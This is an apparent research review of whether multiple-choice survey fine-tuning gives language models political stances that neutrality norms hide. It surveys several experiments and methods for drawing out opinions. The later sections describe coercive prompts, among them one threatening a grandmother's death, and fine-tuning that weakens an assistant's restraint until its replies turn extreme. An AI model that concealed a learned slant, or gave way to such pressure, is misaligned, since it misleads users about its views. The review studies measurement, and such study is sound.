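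Economists can calculate how much the selection could bias the results. Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, studied the Job Corps, a US job-training programme. Wages are visible only for people who have jobs, and the programme may itself affect who gets one. Lee's procedure trims the larger group to find the highest and lowest effects that fit the data. It relies on what *Trimming for Bounds on Treatment Effects with Missing Outcomes* calls a monotonicity restriction. For survey fine-tuning, this means that fine-tuning may turn neutral replies into committed ones but never the reverse.

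Under that assumption, 20 of the fine-tuned model's 50 committed essays would have been committed even without fine-tuning, but nobody knows which 20. If they all oppose the closure, their average stance is +1. If 10 support it and 10 oppose it, the average is 0. The effect of training on their stance is therefore between 0 and +1, so the model may have learned nothing.

Timoneda applied Lee's bounds to the finding that assistants shift their answers toward the user's politics. The finding held for every assistant except Claude on abortion and Grok on Catalan independence. In a stricter check, Timoneda gave each refusal whichever extreme score most weakened the result. On abortion, the finding then held only for GPT-5.5, which answered nearly everyone.

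A high commitment rate is the best protection for essays too. In the masking example with pressure off, 10% of each model's essays remain neutral. In the worst case, the fine-tuned model's neutral essays would all have supported the closure and the starting model's would all have opposed it, but the shift would still be 0.52. With pressure on, 90% of the essays are neutral, and the same worst case would change the shift from 0.08 to −1.72.

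### What a hidden stance would be

Masking requires that a model can have a stance its ordinary essays do not express. This makes sense if the stance is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, describes having a belief as being disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that a language model's dispositional states would be in its weights, while its currently active states would be in the network activity that a prompt triggers. Survey fine-tuning changes only the weights, so a learned stance would have to be dispositional.

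Philosophers also use the word masking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a fragile glass inside packing material. The packing blocks the process by which a blow would normally break the glass, but many philosophers hold that the glass is still fragile. The encyclopedia contrasts this with two kinds of false positive. A "fink" is a device that makes a dead wire live when someone touches it, so the test creates the property. A "mimicker" produces the expected result through a different process. A polystyrene dish is not fragile, but it will still end up in pieces if someone hears it being struck, hates the noise and tears it apart.

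Tests for hidden stances can produce both kinds. A long argument against the closure in the prompt may give the model a stance that lasts only for that conversation, which resembles the fink. A model that argues against the closure because the user told it to, or has already opposed it, is closer to the mimicker. On the dispositional view, a model has a hidden stance if the trained side appears under prompts that do not supply it. For the stance to count as learned from the survey items, that side must also appear more often than it does in the starting model.

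One prompt that reveals an opinion would be weak evidence of masking, since odd wording can push a model's answer either way. Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a stricter test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asking models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They used some of a model's answers about a case to infer a single number, its degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models.

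The method was used to study beliefs about facts, so it would need adapting to political stances. If survey training produced a single underlying stance, measuring it on some prompts should predict which side the model takes when it writes a letter, a speech or a piece of advice. If the measurement predicts only the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, that favours the view that training produced no such stance. Many survey fine-tuning experiments use small models, which may not have a single stance to hide.

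Smolin and Wilder also ask whether a belief belongs to the underlying model, one running conversation, or a persona the model has adopted. They found that a model's beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned. A survey-trained stance might belong to a survey-respondent persona rather than the assistant. Asking the model to write as a respondent could then bring out opposition to the closure, but this would still be a case of absence in the assistant, because it had no such opposition for neutrality norms to hold back in its own essays.

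A deeper objection is that balance may be the assistant's own disposition. Packing material is separate from the glass it protects, but a model's neutrality norms are at least partly in the same weights as any stance it learned. A system prompt is more like packing, since the developer can remove it without changing the model. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* reports that philosophers disagree over whether something inside an object can mask its dispositions. Sungho Choi argues that it cannot. In his example, an object has the same microstructure as a fragile glass and an internal property that would remove that structure if anything struck it. Choi says the object is not fragile. By the same reasoning, an assistant whose own weights reliably produce balanced essays is simply balanced. Several philosophers reject Choi's view.

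Choi and others also dispute the ordinary case of packing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say that a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Similarly, the assistant is not disposed to oppose the closure when asked for an essay, but may be disposed to do so when asked with its neutrality norms weakened. The experiment stays the same, because the two-by-two design compares exactly that narrower disposition in the starting and fine-tuned models. On this view, a positive result would show that the survey training left a stance that appears when the norms are weakened, but not that the stance is the assistant's real opinion and its balance a pretence.

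The objection is stronger when a stance appears only under strange prompts. Manley and Wasserman, whose account the encyclopedia also discusses, say that something has a disposition if it would behave in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of cases. This makes dispositions a matter of degree, but someone has to decide which cases count and how much. If a model opposes the closure in 90% of essays under a prompt that no user would write and in 2% under ordinary prompts, it has a stance only in a weak sense. The case for a hidden stance is stronger when several different side-free prompts, including some that people might use, lead the model to take the same side.

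## What happens to free writing after multiple-choice opinion training

In three experiments, researchers trained a model on short, opinionated answers and then examined what it wrote in its own words. Jo found no change in the writing, while Dierking and colleagues found a large one. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, found that the model gave new political answers but often failed to defend them. Only Jo combined survey fine-tuning with free writing on contested political questions, and none of the three experiments tested a model with its neutrality norms weakened.

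### Survey letters and eight open questions

Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a very small assistant, only on the answer letters of about 1,050 OpinionQA questions. On held-out questions, its average Wasserstein distance from the public's answers fell from about 0.22 to 0.13. Jo then asked the original and fine-tuned models eight open questions and collected 100 replies to each question from each model. Six questions were non-political, such as requests for a joke or the capital of France, and two asked for the model's thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare. Jo reports "no discernible difference" between the models and finds this unsurprising, since the training only concerned the choice of letters.

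Absence would produce this result, but an informal reading could easily miss a masked stance. Jo looked through the replies for general trends and reports no stance scores or commitment rates. In the earlier example of masking, 90 of every 100 essays stay balanced even though the model has learned a strong stance, and someone reading for general trends would probably miss the change in the other ten.

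Even a stance that carried over perfectly would probably be weaker than the one in that example, because Jo trained the model to reproduce the spread of public opinion, not to take a side. If 60% of the public favour the death penalty and 40% oppose it, a model whose committed replies matched the public would have a committed stance of only 0.2. At a commitment rate of 10%, six in every 100 replies would be for and four against, compared with five of each from a model with no lean. A researcher would need about 3,900 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

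Some of the improvement on the survey questions may have come from lower confidence rather than new opinions. Jo also tried temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a fixed number before turning them into probabilities. This makes an overconfident model spread its probability more evenly without changing how it ranks the options. Using one number for every question reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17, so making the model less confident was enough to get more than half of the gain from fine-tuning. If much of the training did only that, the model had few new opinions to express in an essay.

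The model's prose did change when Jo trained another copy on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read", where the answers are words, not letters. That copy wrote shorter replies, broke off about a third of its stories early and repeatedly told the set-up of a joke without the punchline. These are changes of form, and Jo thinks the shorter replies come from training on the marker that ends an answer. But they show that narrow training can affect this model's writing, so training on letters may be part of the reason its writing didn't change after OpinionQA.

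The null result counts against the idea that survey training loosened the neutrality norms. If training had raised the number of replies that take a side from 10 in 100 to 60, even an informal reader would probably have noticed. It is still possible that the norms hide a learned stance, that there is no stance to hide, or that the stance is weak and partly hidden.

### Everyday choices carried into prose

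Dierking and colleagues trained their models on CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions with two possible actions each. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or keep the itinerary flexible. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, and each action represents one end, or pole, of a dimension. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model to choose one pole and another to choose the opposite, making 12 copies. They trained the copies to answer with the full sentence describing the action.

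They then took questions the copies had not seen, removed the two options, and asked each copy to explain its view in a few sentences. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated each reply from 1 to 7, with 4 as balanced. For the 12 copies of Llama-3.1, with 7 always representing the trained pole, the average rose from 4.00 before training to 5.54 after only 48 training steps and 6.09 at the end, which is 0.70 on the scale from −1 to +1. Reinforcement learning on the same choices had a similar effect, and more pressure toward the rewarded pole made the prose more one-sided.

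Loosened neutrality norms cannot explain an average of 0.70. They would move both copies for a dimension toward the model's existing lean, and the two scores would roughly cancel. The average can reach 0.70 only if the copies move apart, so they must have learned different stances.

Neutrality norms can't have done much to keep those stances out of the replies either. No reply can score above +1, so an average of 0.70 means at least 70% of the rated replies took a side. This is probably because developers have little reason to train an assistant to be even-handed about holiday itineraries. In a separate experiment, Dierking and colleagues found that only 24% of a related model's free replies about individualism and collectivism were neutral before training.

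Their rating procedure leaves out some neutral replies. The judge discards refusals and replies that only describe when each side applies, without addressing the situation in the question. A balanced essay could therefore be left out of the average instead of scoring 0. Among the models trained by reinforcement learning, the share of usable replies ranged from 66% to 93%. The models under the strongest pressure averaged 0.72, with 67% of their replies usable. Counting the discarded replies as neutral would reduce that average to about 0.48, which is still a large shift.

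The evidence on free writing is also narrow, even though the paper covers three model families. The scores above come only from Llama-3.1, with one reply per question and one training run per copy. For GPT-4.1 mini, Dierking and colleagues scored 75 free replies at each stage of training, and the model was instructed to take the untrained side in all of them.

Still, the experiment rules out the strongest form of absence, in which training on fixed options can never affect free writing. It provides much less evidence about masking, because the model readily took sides on the questions used.

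Dierking and colleagues also ran a smaller replication with Pew questions, which is closer to survey fine-tuning. They chose questions on which two groups, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, had opposite majorities of more than 65%, and trained one copy of the model toward each group's answers. The starting model already gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the held-out political questions. After training, each copy's answers matched its own group's 93% of the time on average. But the replication measured only the probabilities of answer letters, not free writing, so the paper has free replies about trips and team leaders but none about abortion or gun control.

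### Arguing for the untrained side

Dierking and colleagues also measured steerability, which is how well a model adopts a view when told to. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1, with the free-reply scores converted to the scale from −1 to +1. In the second column, +1 is the side that training favoured. In the third, +1 is the opposite side, which the prompt told the model to take. The last column gives the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model followed instructions toward both sides.

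| Training steps | Free replies, no instruction | Free replies, told to take the untrained side | Multiple-choice steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 88% |
| 48 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 27% |
| 1,314 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| End of training | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.9% |

After 1,314 training steps, the copies chose the trained option on almost every question, even when the prompt told them to choose the other. When the same copies answered in prose, without options, they still leaned toward the other side when told to. The two measures are not on the same scale, but under these prompts they favour opposite sides.

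Neutrality norms cannot cause this gap, because the prose is not neutral. Training seems to have made the model's choice of options more rigid than the stance in its writing. Likewise, a survey-trained model that picks "oppose" 95 times in 100 may take a much weaker stance in prose than in its multiple-choice answers, even without neutrality norms. That possibility lies between masking and absence, and comparing multiple-choice answers with ordinary essays would not distinguish it from either.

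To find out why steering failed, Dierking and colleagues added a recognition test, in which the model reads a description of one pole and picks which of the two options matches it. If a model passes this test but does not follow the steering instruction, they count that as a refusal. Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too, and the overall recognition rate fell from 76% to 11%.

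Refusal here means ignoring an instruction, not declining to discuss politics, so the finding is not direct evidence about neutrality norms. It does make it less likely that the trained models fully understood the other side's position and merely withheld it. But the recognition test is itself multiple-choice, so a model that picks the trained option whatever the prompt asks will fail both tests, even if it still understands both sides. The models' free replies suggest that they still partly understand both sides.

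The loss was also easy to repair. Further training on recognition questions alone brought multiple-choice steerability up to 95%, while the copies still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. In free replies, the default stance fell from 0.70 to 0.48, and the average stance under instruction rose to 0.88. The steering prompts resemble the recognition prompts, which may explain part of the recovery, and one of the 12 copies gave few usable free replies. Even so, a model with a one-sided default can still argue well for either side on request, so this skill is poor evidence that a model has no stance.

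### Sports teams and political ratings

Terry used training data with no politics in it. He fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?" He trained one copy on 98 answers naming teams from coastal US states and the other on 99 naming teams from the American South. The question has no answer options, so this is not survey fine-tuning, but the answers are just as short and come without reasons. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative.

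He then asked each model to rate its support for nine political positions and institutions from 0 to 9. The starting model put at least 95% of its probability on a single digit for eight of the nine. Both copies' ratings varied more. They sometimes rated gay marriage 1, which the starting model was nearly certain to rate 9, and often rated the immigration agency ICE 0, which the starting model had rated 5. The copies gave similar ratings on most questions and showed no clear political direction. For example, both became more supportive of gun rights but also of abortion.

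Terry tested whether the copies could defend such answers by inserting an extreme rating as the model's own reply and asking it to elaborate, 50 times for each rating. Sometimes the copies defended the rating, for example by explaining that the 1 for gay marriage was meant to show a lack of support. Other times they retracted it ("My response should have been a 9") or argued for the opposite view. Some explanations were nonsense, especially the coastal copy's. The copies also struggled to explain ratings that agreed with the starting model's usual answers. The starting model nearly always justified its own ratings, typically after a disclaimer that an AI has no personal opinions.

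Terry's loosened-norms hypothesis is that the copies may have learned "to express opinions at all", since an assistant normally disclaims personal preferences and the training data consists entirely of plain statements of preference. The two copies changed in similar ways, which supports the hypothesis because it suggests that the form of the answers mattered more than the choice of teams. But loosened norms should reveal a lean the model already had, and the gay marriage ratings moved away from the model's existing lean, from a near-certain 9 to an occasional 1. The starting model also gave numerical ratings before the training, so the ratings cannot show whether training made it more willing to answer.

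The scattered ratings and muddled explanations fit better with Terry's other suggestion, that the training made the model less coherent and its answers noisier. Some explanations did defend an extreme rating, but they are weak evidence of a stance, because a model may defend a number only to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. Nothing in the experiment points to a political stance that neutrality norms were hiding. The experiment also gives researchers a reason to be careful with survey-trained models, since a change in ratings after training may not reflect any opinion the model could express in prose.

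### Wider effects on choices and judgments

Two further experiments show how far the effects of short-answer training can spread, though neither scored essays. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on simulated feedback based on OpinionQA. One model in each pair learned from an audience that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other from the reverse. The training questions and candidate answers were the same for both.

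They then tested the pairs on 160 new survey questions that divide the two parties. The paired models chose different answers on 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. Some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs. But in all five runs for each base model, the version trained on mostly Democratic feedback chose answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. Loosened norms would have affected both models in a pair alike, so the political direction must have come from the feedback.

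The effect can also extend to subjects not covered in the training. Törnberg and colleagues left one broad issue area, such as economic policy, out of the training at a time and tested the models only on that area. Qwen kept about two-thirds of its partisan gap with one prompt format and more than four-fifths with another. The effect transferred less consistently in the other two models. At least in Qwen, the training did more than teach answers to particular questions, but choosing an answer is different from defending it in an essay.

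In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task even less like a survey. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to rate how much statements motivated them, with a single digit from 1 to 6. They set the target rating to 1 for one value at a time, such as security or achievement, and kept the model's earlier ratings for all other values. They then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone who has just paid off their own debts refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should assign a higher probability to the verdict that the writer was wrong to refuse.

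For most of the values tested, the verdicts moved in the expected direction, with average gains of 5.1%, 10.6% and 18.5% across the three models. These gains are relative to a model trained on the same prompts with its ratings unchanged, so a general effect of survey training would not produce them. For conformity, the survey ratings changed, but the verdicts did not change to match in any of the three models. The scoring gives partial credit for probability that moves to the verdict favouring neither side, so some of the gains could come from models becoming more neutral.

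Training on single digits can thus affect how a model judges a long story it has never seen. This is evidence against the version of the absence explanation in which training changes only the model's choice of answer letter. But Nie and colleagues measured the probabilities of fixed verdicts and didn't have the models write arguments. The disputes were also personal rather than political.

### Why the results differ

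The five experiments differ in so many ways that no single factor explains their results.

| Experiment | Starting models | Trained answer | What was tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | Llama-3.2 1B Instruct | Letters, matching the public's spread | Free replies on two political topics | No visible change |
| Dierking and colleagues | Llama-3.1 | Option sentences, always from one side | Free replies on everyday choices | Stance rose from 0 to 0.70 |
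| Terry | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Names of sports teams | Political ratings and explanations | Scattered ratings, often not justified |
| Törnberg and colleagues | Three models, 1.5B to 20B | Answers preferred by a partisan audience | Chosen answers to survey questions | Paired models moved apart |
| Nie and colleagues | Three models, 7B to 8B | Digits, low for one value | Verdicts on personal disputes | Shifts for most values |

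The form of the trained answer is one plausible reason why Jo and Dierking and colleagues disagree. Ordinary prose almost never opens with a letter, so making "B" more likely need not change how a free reply begins. A sentence such as "I would keep the itinerary flexible" is a natural opening for a free reply, and a model that opens with it will usually go on to defend it. Copying can't fully explain the difference, because the free replies concerned new questions whose options the model had never seen. But training on sentences, unlike training on letters, may have taught the model to begin with a decision.

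The training targets also differed. Dierking and colleagues marked the same side as correct every time, which gives a model a simple rule to apply in new situations. Jo's target was the distribution of public opinion, which favours different sides on different questions and is often close to an even split. A model could match that distribution well without acquiring anything a reader would recognise as a point of view.

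Model size is a weaker explanation. Jo's model is the smallest in the table, and small models may not have a stable stance, but the smallest of the three models that Törnberg and colleagues compared changed the most. The amount of training had a large effect in their experiment. The paired Qwen models differed on 40.9% of the questions after the main version of the training, but on only 3.1% after a lighter version.

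The two experiments differ in how contested their topics are, and this difference matters most for masking. A trained stance appeared in free replies about everyday choices, where neutrality norms are weak, but Jo saw none in replies about the death penalty and healthcare, where the norms are usually stronger. Masking would produce this pattern. However, the experiments also differ in answer form, training target and model, and any of these differences could produce it without masking.

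In training, Dierking and colleagues told the model not to assume any nationality or biography and to answer from the perspective it "would normally take", so it was trained to give answers as its own. The free-reply prompt repeats that wording, presents the task as a questionnaire and asks for the model's view, which leaves little reason for a disclaimer. It is unclear whether the stance would be as strong if the prompt simply asked for an essay.

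Much survey fine-tuning asks the model to speak for someone else rather than for itself. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), for instance, the prompt describes a persona and tells the model to answer as that survey respondent, using only a single whole number. Suh and colleagues' prompts likewise name a group. If a model trained this way writes balanced essays, it may only have learned to speak for respondents, so the essays would not show that short-answer training in general fails to affect free writing.

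Models' multiple-choice answers and free text also disagree to some extent without survey training. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared matched multiple-choice and open-text answers from seven models. The political scores of the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of cases. A survey-trained model whose essays disagree with its multiple-choice answers on about 30% of questions might therefore be no more inconsistent than an ordinary assistant.

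The Pew replication by Dierking and colleagues comes closest to a fair test. They already have copies of a model trained toward opposite sides of real political questions and a prompt for collecting free replies. They would only need to remove the options from the held-out questions and score what the copies write, including how often they take no side. If the two copies argued for opposite sides, the training would have taught them stances that they express in free writing even on contested topics. If both wrote balanced replies, it would be equally possible that neutrality norms were hiding their opinions and that they had none to hide, until someone weakened those norms and asked again.

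## Removing the neutrality pressure

To test for masking, researchers must make a model take sides without telling it which side to take. They can do this with prompts or by retraining the model to be less guarded. The table shows five kinds of prompt applied to the town-centre dispute, from mildest to strongest.

| Method | Example wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the model's own view | "What do you think the town should do?" | The model says it has no views |
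| Permit opinions in the system prompt | "You may give opinions on political questions." | The neutrality is in the weights, not the instructions |
| Demand a side | "Take a clear stance, for or against." | The model may favour "yes" or "no" whatever the proposal |
| Limit the length | "Answer in at most 30 words." | A very short reply is close to a survey answer |
| Assign a role | "At a town hall meeting, a neighbour asks for your opinion." | The role may bring its own politics |

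### Asking and permitting

The simplest method is to ask for an opinion and keep asking. Timoneda's scripted users did this without favouring a side. On climate change, they asked for the assistant's "honest take" and then for a direct answer that didn't present both sides. Gemma still never took a position on abortion. It began with long accounts of both sides and, when pressed, replied that the question has no objective answer.

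Pressing worked better on Grok 3, though only with some users. After being pressed a second time, it took a position on abortion with 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones. With strongly conservative users, it took only two positions across all three rounds of questions. A test for masking should therefore use prompts from a user who has revealed nothing about their politics.

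Repeatedly pressing a model can also change its stance. Each press moved Grok 4.3's answers to the climate question 0.85 points closer to the scientific consensus on Timoneda's 0–10 scale, or 0.17 on the scale from −1 to +1. Grok answered the question nearly every time, so the movement can't come from a change in which replies took a side.

A system prompt that permits opinions lets researchers keep the user's request the same whether the neutrality pressure is on or off. The prompt could also allow the model to answer that it has no view, which would avoid forcing an opinion where none exists. But a model trained to disclaim opinions may give that answer whatever it has learned. Permission can cancel a company's instruction to stay neutral, but researchers who run a downloaded model usually have no such instruction to cancel. There is little evidence on how well permission alone works, because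 most experiments with political system prompts tell the model which politics to adopt.

### Demanding a side

The best-known experiment on forced answers is now mainly of historical interest. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to ten assistants, including early versions of GPT-4 and Llama 2. The test offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. When the prompt listed the options but didn't require a choice, four of the ten models never chose one, and the newer version of GPT-3.5 chose one for only one of the 62 statements. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, failed to choose about a quarter of the time.

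Röttger and colleagues then read 100 of the replies that had not chosen an option. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. But 22 replies argued for one side, 63 argued for both, and six refused to answer. A reply can therefore include a disclaimer and still argue for one side, so researchers who score every disclaimer as 0 may miss a stance.

Researchers also tried four increasingly forceful demands. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest added that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. Under these demands, GPT-3.5 chose an option at least 80.6% of the time, while GPT-4 almost never did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt included threats. More forceful wording does not always make models choose an option more often, so researchers need to measure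 how often each model does so with each prompt.

Röttger and colleagues next removed the answer options and asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral for free text in ten situations, such as a newspaper commentary, a podcast or a town hall meeting. The prompts still demanded a clear stance. GPT-3.5 took a side in about 91% of these replies, although it had almost never chosen an option when the prompt didn't demand one. A masking test needs roughly that commitment rate. But the researchers did not collect free text without the demand, so we cannot tell how much of the increase came from the demand and how much from the situations.

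The side a model took depended heavily on the answer format. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple-choice answers but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any statement. Hidden opinions would be unlikely to produce such a one-way pattern. More likely, the models tended to agree when choosing an option, to disagree when writing, or both. *Framing the Narrative* gives the tendency to agree, known as acquiescence bias, as a reason for collecting free-text answers as well as multiple-choice ones.

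Newer models still give different answers in different formats, as the mismatches in *Framing the Narrative* show. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared the questionnaire answers of models such as GPT-5.4 with their votes on 48 real Swiss referendums. Most leaned left on the questionnaire but voted like moderates. They rarely abstained, even though some proposals had divided the parties. Both formats had fixed options, so the comparison does not show what the models would write in free text.

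The referendum votes also show that a forced answer can look like an opinion. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight, which the paper attributes to an aversion to change rather than ideology. A model with the same aversion would oppose closing the town centre to cars because that would be a change. If survey fine-tuning had also favoured opposition, a researcher could easily mistake the aversion for an opinion learned from fine-tuning.

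One remedy is to reverse the proposal. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) gave 11 older models 89 political statements in three versions: the original, a rewording and a version expressing the opposite political view. They do not count a model as biased if it agrees with both a statement and its opposite. For the town centre, half the prompts could ask whether to close it to cars and half whether to keep it open to them. A model that opposes the closure in both versions has to answer no to one and yes to the other, so a habit of saying no would not explain its answers.

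Researchers can also let the model decline to answer. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) does this but offers no middle category, because survey respondents use the middle to mean both moderate agreement and indecision. A decline option lowers the commitment rate, but it makes the remaining answers easier to interpret.

Even a carefully worded demand for an answer should be tested in several versions, because a stance that appears under only one wording may just reflect that wording. Across the ten free-text situations, Mistral gave answers on both sides of 10 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 did so on 13. The multiple-choice answers were even less stable. With ten near-identical wordings of the question, Mistral gave contradictory answers on 14 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23.

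### Word limits and roles

A word limit works by leaving less room for balance. Current assistants often add opposing arguments even when users ask for one side; in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), five leading models did so in 27 to 42% of replies. But an assistant can still give both sides within a 30-word limit. "Supporters expect cleaner air. Shopkeepers fear for their trade" takes nine words, and a noncommittal answer such as "It depends" takes two.

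Limiting the model to "yes" or "no" in effect gives it answer options again. A model that learned only how to choose survey options might then give the trained answer, which researchers could mistake for an opinion that the neutrality norms had hidden. A limit of 30 or 40 words and a request for a reason would leave room for an argument without inviting a full account of both sides. Researchers also need to check that both models follow the limit equally well, since training on very short answers may make the fine-tuned model more likely to drop its caveats.

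Asking an assistant to play a human, such as a speaker at a town hall meeting, removes the usual reason for a disclaimer like "As an AI, I have no opinions." Asking for a piece of writing can also reduce refusals. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that six assistants refused in only 0.9% of 146,350 outputs on issues in the Swedish election. The study classifies neutral writing separately from refusals, so the other 99.1% did not necessarily take a side.

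A role with no stated politics can still change a model's answers. *LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora et al., 2024) collected 156,240 replies to the Political Compass Test from six models told to answer as people of different ages, genders, nationalities, social classes and political leanings. In the multiple-choice answers, stating a political leaning had a large effect in nearly every case, but gender and class also changed the scores of almost all the models. Age and nationality had no statistically significant effect. "A 48-year-old resident" is therefore probably a safer role than "a working-class woman", although a role with no significant average effect could still matter on a particular issue. For example, a 48-year-old shopkeeper would be a poor choice for the town-centre dispute.

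The role of survey respondent is also risky because it may bring out a stance that belongs only to the respondent persona. Two of the ten situations that Röttger and colleagues used, a telephone call from a survey interviewer and a personal blog, could help check for this. If a survey-trained model opposed the closure on the telephone but not in the blog, that would point to absence. If it also opposed the closure in the blog, the podcast and the town hall, masking would be a better explanation, provided the starting model did not do the same.

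### When the prompt supplies the side

With all these methods, the prompt may create the stance it is meant to reveal. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), models given no political instructions chose the neutral answer to 37.93% of questions. They did so for only 1.92% under one political framing, and for less than 1% under the most extreme authoritarian and libertarian framings. However, these framings also told the models what politics to express.

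The main control, as in the two-by-two design, is to give the starting model the same prompt. Suppose a survey-trained model writes as a shopkeeper and its essays average +0.85, where +1 is full opposition to the closure. If the starting model averages +0.80 in the same role, survey training can account for only the difference of 0.05, so the high average doesn't show that the model learned a strong hidden stance from the survey.

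However, the control doesn't help if a prompt pushes both models close to the maximum score. If the starting model scores +0.80, the fine-tuned model can score at most 0.20 higher, however much it learned. A better prompt would make the starting model take sides often but split its essays about equally between the two sides. Researchers could try several prompts on the starting model, keep those that meet both conditions, and then collect new essays from both models. They would need new essays because the first batch may have been evenly split by chance.

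Comparing the two models doesn't show whether the survey content or fine-tuning itself caused a difference. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning significantly changed models' political scores, even though the training data contained little that should affect their politics. A third model, trained on the same number of survey questions about non-political subjects, would help separate these two possible causes. If it also began to oppose the closure, the political survey answers could not be the whole explanation.

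### Training that changes the norm

Researchers can also weaken neutrality by altering the model itself, either by intervening in its internal activity to remove refusals or by fine-tuning it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) argues that political leanings remain inside a model after post-training has made its writing balanced. One fine-tuning experiment suggests how much an assistant's habits can hold back.

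Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. They wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions of the answers in dry academic prose. For example, the right-leaning answer about the best tax base stresses the economic cost of taxing capital, while the left-leaning one stresses how concentrated wealth is. The researchers then rewrote every version in the friendly tone of a standard assistant, keeping the questions, structure and content the same.

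The slant spread to subjects that the training had not covered, such as criminal justice and the environment, but it spread less when the training answers used the assistant tone. To look for extreme views, Graham and colleagues asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", mostly about social groups, and collected 20 replies to each. They also used two sets of 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing or left-wing content, many of which pushed the model toward such content. The table gives the share of extreme replies to the open questions and the average extremity, from 0 to 1, on the two prompt sets.

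| Training answers | Open questions | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0% | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning, academic | 28% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Right-leaning, assistant tone | 2% | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Balanced, academic | 0% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Balanced, assistant tone | 0% | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Left-leaning, academic | 1% | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning, assistant tone | 0% | 0.08 | 0.29 |

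On the open questions, neither the academic tone nor the right-leaning content was enough by itself to produce many extreme replies. The balanced academic model gave none, so losing the assistant's usual voice did not by itself bring out such views. The model trained on right-leaning answers in the assistant tone gave very few, yet it scored as high on the right-wing prompts as the model trained on right-leaning answers in the academic tone. This looks like masking, in which a learned slant stays out of replies to ordinary questions but appears under stronger prompting.

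The right-wing score alone is weak evidence for this, because the prompts often supplied the extreme position and the balanced academic model scored 0.28 too. Comparing models trained in opposite directions is more informative, since both received the same prompts. In the assistant tone, the right-leaning model scored 0.21 higher than the left-leaning one on the right-wing prompts and 0.15 lower on the left-wing prompts. Unless that difference is chance, much of it must come from the content of the training. In the academic tone, the gaps were only 0.11 and 0.06, partly because the training made both models more extreme in both directions. Answers in both tones thus seem to have taught the model a slant, but the academic ones seem to have weakened its general restraint more.

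If that reading is right, an assistant's habits can hide most signs of a learned slant from someone who asks only plain questions. These habits are also fairly easy to weaken, since 200 academic answers were enough to make an average of 28% of replies extreme. That average is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 48%, and the rate ranged from 0% on gay marriage and women in leadership to 70% on Jewish people. The measure also counts only extreme replies, so it treats a reply with a mild right-wing lean the same as a balanced one.

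Tone did not have the same effect in every dataset. Graham and colleagues also trained models on a music snob's praise of classical music. The assistant-tone version gave extreme replies to 12% of the open questions, compared with 7% for the original. The difference is well within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the assistant tone reduced extreme replies. In a replication of the economics experiment on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open-weight model, the slant spread in the same directions but less strongly.

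The experiment cannot settle whether survey fine-tuning produces a hidden stance, because its training answers were 200 paragraphs that each argued for a position, the same kind of writing in which the slant later appeared. A survey item trains the model to choose a letter and gives it no argument to imitate. Even if neutrality norms can hide a slant learned from paragraphs, training on letters may not create one.

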